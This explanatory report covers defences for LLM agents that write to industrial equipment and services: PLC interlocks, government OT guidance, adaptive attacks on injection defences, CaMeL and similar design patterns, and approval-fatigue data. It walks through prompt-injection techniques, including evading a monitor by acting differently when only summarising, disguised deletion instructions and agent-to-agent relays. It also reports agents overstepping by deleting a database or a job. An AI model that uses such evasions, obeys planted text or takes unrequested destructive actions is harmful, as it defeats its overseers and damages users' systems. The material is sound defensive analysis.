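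The factory could put the same rules in the MCP server, where they would be easier to change but would apply only to requests that pass through that server. A plain Modbus PLC will accept a write from any other program on the network, so rules in the PLC are needed to cover those writes too. A careful factory would use both, so that the MCP server can return the reason for a refusal to the model and the PLC can reject any prohibited write that the server didn't stop.

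### Live runs on an air-handling plant

A system with many of these limits has operated real equipment. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) connected models to a test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research that supplies very dry air to a chamber. A PLC controls the plant's commercial equipment, and several research groups use the plant daily.

Every command from a model passes through one program, which makes the same checks in every run:

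1. The tag is on the list allowed for this run.
2. The value is within the permitted range.
3. No person has written to the plant recently.
4. The change respects absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time since the last change.

The program then writes the value, reads it back and records the command. It also records the commands it refuses. The third check is useful because an operator who has just changed a setting by hand probably had a reason that isn't in the model's input.

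The agents brought the air into its target range in 12 of 14 live runs, so strict limits can leave a model enough freedom to do useful work, at least on this plant. The runs didn't test the limits against an attacker, and there were too few of them to reveal rare errors.

The study is also relevant to the problem in the timber kiln. One of the plant's sensors is known to read high, and its humidity sensors are unreliable in very dry air. Joo and Kim gave the models a text of about 45,000 characters describing such faults, the connections between machines, and lessons from past incidents. With this text, models avoided the most tempting misjudgment about 20 percentage points more often on nine tasks built from the plant's records. The smallest model's overall score rose as much as the largest's. However, somebody has to write and update such a text for each plant, and it can't describe undiscovered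 faults.

### Government guidance and what it costs

The fullest official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is voluntary. CISA published it on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The guidance sorts a plant's computers into levels, from sensors and motors at level 0 through PLCs at level 1 and SCADA at level 2 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. It places small predictive models, such as those that detect a failing bearing, at the lower levels. Large language models typically belong at the business levels, where they can work on data exported from the plant. Most of the systems described above go well beyond this by letting a language model write to equipment.

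The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, because the models can invent plausible but false information. For other decisions, they advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, so a person who only monitors the system may intervene too late. Owners should log an AI system's actions under a separate identity, which would help an investigator distinguish its write commands from an operator's.

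The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. The strictest version uses a hardware link that can only transmit out of the plant. A model outside the plant can't write to the heater, whatever instructions it has read. It also can't fetch readings that the plant doesn't already send, and an operator has to enter its recommended setpoints by hand. An operator who trusts the model may still enter 68 during filling, so the interlock remains necessary.

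A less strict option divides the network into zones and blocks all traffic between them that the owner hasn't explicitly allowed. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that plants that follow the relevant standards in this way should have little risk from AI embedded in their control systems. That seems right for an AI feature that tries to contact an outside server, but it is too optimistic for an assistant with permission to write setpoints, because a wrong setpoint would travel over a connection the owner had allowed.

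Plants with serious hazards usually also have an independent safety system, with its own sensors and its own way to shut equipment down. For the sauce tank, this could be a separate thermostat that cuts the heater's power at 80 °C. This would work even if a model had rewritten the PLC's program, as long as the model had no connection to the thermostat. The thermostat protects people and equipment but not the sauce, because 68 °C is below its limit. If the factory lowered the limit to protect the sauce, the thermostat would interrupt every cleaning cycle.

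Equipment can also have a local setting that blocks remote commands, so that a motor, for example, can start only if someone goes to it in person. Help Net Security reports that in laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, such a setting stopped a model from starting a motor on one run, although the models often got around other obstacles.

Finally, the guidance tells owners to make sure a plant can return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI system fails. This works only while the staff still know how to run the plant without AI, and the agencies warn that relying on AI can erode those skills.

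The guidance doesn't set out what these measures cost in usefulness, but much of it follows from how they work:

| Measure | Effect on a wrong command | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| One-way link | The model can't send it | The model can only advise, using the data it is given |
| Human approval | An operator can refuse it | Changes wait for a person, including at night |
| Interlock in the PLC | The PLC refuses it in the wrong phase | Engineers must define each phase and update the rules when the process changes |
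| Independent safety system | Equipment shuts down before conditions become dangerous | False alarms stop production |
| Return to conventional control | Staff can stop further commands | The company must maintain a second way to run the plant |

For the sauce tank, a one-way link would remove most of the benefit, since the assistant was meant to adjust the heater. An interlock takes a few lines of code and some of an engineer's time, and it would also block a 68 that an operator typed by mistake. A one-way link is the better choice for a plant where a wrong setpoint could injure someone, because the assistant's convenience matters little by comparison and an operator can enter the occasional change by hand.

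## Limiting what a misled model can do

An interlock or ownership check protects only a single tank or function. A company that connects a model to dozens of services also wants defences that work regardless of which system receives the command. It can make the model harder to mislead, lock the model's plan before it reads outside text, separate abilities that are dangerous in combination, or ask a person to approve risky actions.

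Developers designed most of these defences with attackers in mind. They vary in how well they deal with the other two origins of unintended commands, the model's own errors and the pursuit of a legitimate goal by unauthorised means:

| Defence | Attacker's text | Model's error | Unauthorised means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injection, and filters | Fewer attacks succeed | No effect | No effect |
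| Plan fixed in advance | Can't add actions, but may change values | A mistaken plan still runs | Agent can't improvise when it meets an obstacle |
| Dangerous abilities kept apart | Breaks the chain that serious attacks need | Helps only if the error needs the missing ability | Helps only if the method needs the missing ability |
| Confirmation by a person | Works if the person notices | Works if the person notices | Works if the person notices |

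### Adaptive attacks on training and filters

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests mislead, because a real attacker studies the defence and adapts the attack to it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one.

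In one automated method, a language model writes variations on an attack, a program tries them and scores the results, and the highest-scoring variations become the starting point for the next round. More than 500 people also took part in an online attack competition.

Two of the 12 defences mainly guard against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to obtain harmful content. The results for prompt injection include:

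| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks or encodes the outside text so that the model can recognise it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens text for attacks | Over 90% |
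| PIGuard | A separate model screens text for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

On fixed attacks, the first two had success rates as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

Attackers can adapt to MELON, a defence that runs the model twice. In the second run, the application replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the outside text. Attackers who knew this told the model to ignore their instructions if it was only summarising, so the harmful call appeared only in the first run.

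One attack that got past Protect AI's filter was disguised as a routine company policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a temporary tracking file. A filter strict enough to block this text would also block many genuine workplace emails.

The automated attackers had some advantages, such as receiving the filter's confidence score after each attempt in the filter tests, which an outsider would rarely see. But the human participants had only limited feedback, and they collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

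Developers have reported better results since then. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which checks each action before it runs. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a comparable check and 19.03% without one. OpenAI has since updated its check.

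Trajectory Labs had optimised these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test, so the zero is the kind of result that Nasr and colleagues warn about. It is also weak evidence about auto mode, because attacks on the same Claude models without the extra checks succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts on average.

Even perfect resistance to injection would not have saved PocketOS's database, since no attacker had written anything for the agent to read.

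### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that some injections will succeed and restrict what can follow. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build an agent like this:

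| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside text | Alter the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
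| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside text | Alter the values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program, which then runs on the outside data | Alter values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes the final answer | Influence the step before the removal |

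The last pattern deals with attacks by the user. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query. The application then deletes the request, including the discount instructions, before the model writes the quote.

With the action selector, the shop's assistant could only open a customer's latest order or the password settings. The order page would go straight to the customer, so nothing in a courier's note could reach the model. This also limits the harm from the model's own errors, because the worst it could do is open the wrong page. But the assistant could no longer read the note and tell the customer which neighbour has the parcel.

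Each pattern depends on a program to enforce the restriction. TicketOracle's allow-list was only text in a prompt, and a planted review bypassed it on one model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. Their patterns provide stronger protection by preventing the agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks, which suits a shop's agent better than a personal assistant.

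### One task under CaMeL

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system from Google DeepMind, tries to keep more of that flexibility. It builds on the dual-model pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the weakness in his design that CaMeL addresses.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model receives this request but never the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

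```python
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes. Adding an instruction to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files and the quarantined model has no tools. But the attacker can also replace Bob's address with their own. Under Willison's original design, the assistant would then follow its plan correctly and send the document to the attacker.

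CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on one of CaMeL's successors, describes one kind of tag that records where a value came from and another that records who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it is untrusted too. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter applies a policy that might allow the email only if the recipient is a known contact with permission to read the document. If the address fails this check, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user.

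The attacker could instead change the document's name. If Bob isn't allowed to read the new document, the policy can block the email. If he is, the assistant sends him the wrong document and every check passes.

The fixed plan also limits what an agent can do when no attacker is involved. Under CaMeL, PocketOS's agent could have searched for a token and deleted a volume only if the privileged model had written those steps into the program before the problem appeared. However, CaMeL would still run a plan that was wrong from the start.

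Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Willison is wary of giving this job to ordinary users. He writes that he struggles with such rules himself, even after two decades in application security.

### Scores, costs and successors

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, provide newer figures from an extended version of AgentDojo. They divided its tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator that delegates work to them, and ran 949 attack cases on each model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

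| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL helped the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro most. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even with no attack present, which may have lowered the success rate of attacks against it.

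All the attacks that still succeeded under CaMeL happened where one agent passed work to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator included the summary in its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and added the email to its plan. Tenable had exploited a similar weakness between SearchGPT and ChatGPT.

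Multi-CaMeL, the team's extension, has separate channels for instructions and data. The orchestrator can write "send the attached text to Julie", but the interpreter blocks it from copying anything from a tool result into that instruction. CaMeL's tracking can miss a dependency when outside data only decides which branch of a program runs, and multi-CaMeL inherits this known gap. The team switched off all policies in its tests, so the results measure the fixed plan and not the checks on individual values.

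Usefulness fell by more than "comparable" suggests. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the drop on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment. Applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

Most of the failures happened because the model had to write its program before it had any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can try another tool, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already allows for it. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The program carried on with the wrong data because it had no check for that case. A fixed plan can therefore make some of a model's own errors harder to catch.

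The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program covering everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

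An attacker can still steer such an agent down a branch that its plan already contains. In one test, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan included a step to find and close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this because a click has no fixed meaning, and desktop applications have no equivalent of the web requests that CELLMATE checks.

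CaMeL's policies run only when the program reaches a tool call. CaMeLoT also checks the program before it starts, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. For the shop, a rule might require the program to check the order's price before issuing any refund. This rule would catch a program that left out the check, but not one that refunded the wrong order.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

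Many developers will never build an interpreter like CaMeL's, but they can take the simpler step of limiting which abilities they combine. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication, as the Supabase demonstration did. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft.

A misled model can also do harm without stealing data, as the pump in the WinCC demonstration showed. Even if a developer blocks every route for leaking data, the agent may still be able to wipe a disk.

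Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) goes some way towards answering this. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C includes writing as well as sending, so the rule covers the pump. An assistant that reads email and controls a plant has all three properties, and a person should approve its actions. Meta gives an example for each permitted pair:

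| Properties | Example | How the developer limits the third |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't open addresses it has made up |
| A and C | Research assistant that fills in forms on many sites | Its browser starts without the user's logins |
| B and C | Coding agent with access to production systems | A filter admits only text from trusted authors |

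The shop's assistant would have all three properties if it could read courier notes, look up customers' orders and pay refunds. The shop could remove the notes from the records the assistant receives, or send its refund requests to an employee.

The rule does little about the other origins of unintended commands, as the last row of the table shows. A coding agent that reads only its own company's files and can change production systems satisfies the rule, yet it could delete a database as PocketOS's agent did. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address mistakes by the agent or excessive privileges, and also recommends giving agents no more access than they need.

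The pairs also allow some attacks. A travel assistant with A and B can give its user false information, which the user may then act on. Relying on trusted authors is not a complete safeguard either, since a colleague may forward an attacker's email without reading it closely.

### What a confirmation should show

Several of these defences end by asking a person, so they depend on what the dialog contains. "Send the document to Bob?" would be useless in the CaMeL example, because the user does want to send Bob the document. A better dialog would give the final values and their source:

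```
Send "Budget 2027.xlsx" to bob@mail.example?

The address came from:  meeting notes (others can edit this file)
Bob in your contacts:   bob@company.example
You can't recall this email after it is sent.
```

The application should fill in this dialog from the tool call itself. If the model writes the description, an attacker who has misled the model may be able to control the description too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies the same precaution to a second model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. This second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might mislead it.

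The dialog should also describe the effect of the whole command. If a coding agent asks to run a script it wrote, the user can learn very little from the script's name. Anthropic's checker evaluates what the script would do, and treats a chain of commands as a single action.

### Approval rates and habit

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the longer plans that the agent presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully, though they can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

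Anthropic tested people's attention to permission requests more directly in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

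The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so developers with a live database might do better. Anthropic also published the figures to support making auto mode the default. Still, the decline within sessions is good evidence that repeated requests reduce attention, since the testers' stakes were equally low throughout.

People also turn off approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Most of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which amounts to approving almost everything. The user in the WinCC test had done much the same by clicking "always accept".

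People often reply that an application should ask for approval only before irreversible actions, so that requests stay rare and users read them. Auto mode's checker similarly looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. If the application had asked the user each time instead of blocking the action, about nine in ten sessions would have had no such request.

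Asking for approval less often should help, but it may not be enough. More than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Those testers had also been answering routine requests, though, and Anthropic did not test people who receive only one or two requests a week.

The application also has to distinguish irreversible actions from reversible ones. At Railway, the same deletion was reversible through the dashboard and permanent through the API. In a factory, almost every write moves or heats something, so asking for confirmation only before irreversible actions would barely reduce the number of requests. Engineers there can set fixed limits for routine changes and require confirmation only for unusual ones.

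### A permitted action that is wrong in context

Auto mode's checker is one of the few general defences its developers built for all three origins, but it has trouble judging what the user has agreed to. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent, trying to help, went beyond what the user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses the engineers examined, the checker detected the danger but misclassified something the user said as permission. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without mentioning that this might overwrite the project's shared history.

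In another case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this because the job might belong to someone else. An ownership check would not have caught the mistake if both jobs had belonged to the user.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised. Narrowing a token's scope reduces the number of mistakes the agent can make, but the right action and the wrong one often need the same permission.

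Suppose a customer has ordered two identical kettles, one for herself and one as a wedding present, and asks the shop's assistant to cancel "the kettle". The assistant cancels the present instead of her own. Both orders are hers, the token permits cancellations, and no attacker's text is involved, so CaMeL would run the plan as written. An interlock can refuse 68 °C during filling because an engineer foresaw that case, but a similar check could not catch this mistake because the shop's records don't show which kettle is the present.

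Only the customer knows which order she meant. A confirmation that shows the delivery addresses would probably help her much more than one that shows two order numbers. The shop could also hold the kettle for an hour before releasing it to another buyer, in case she approves the wrong cancellation anyway.
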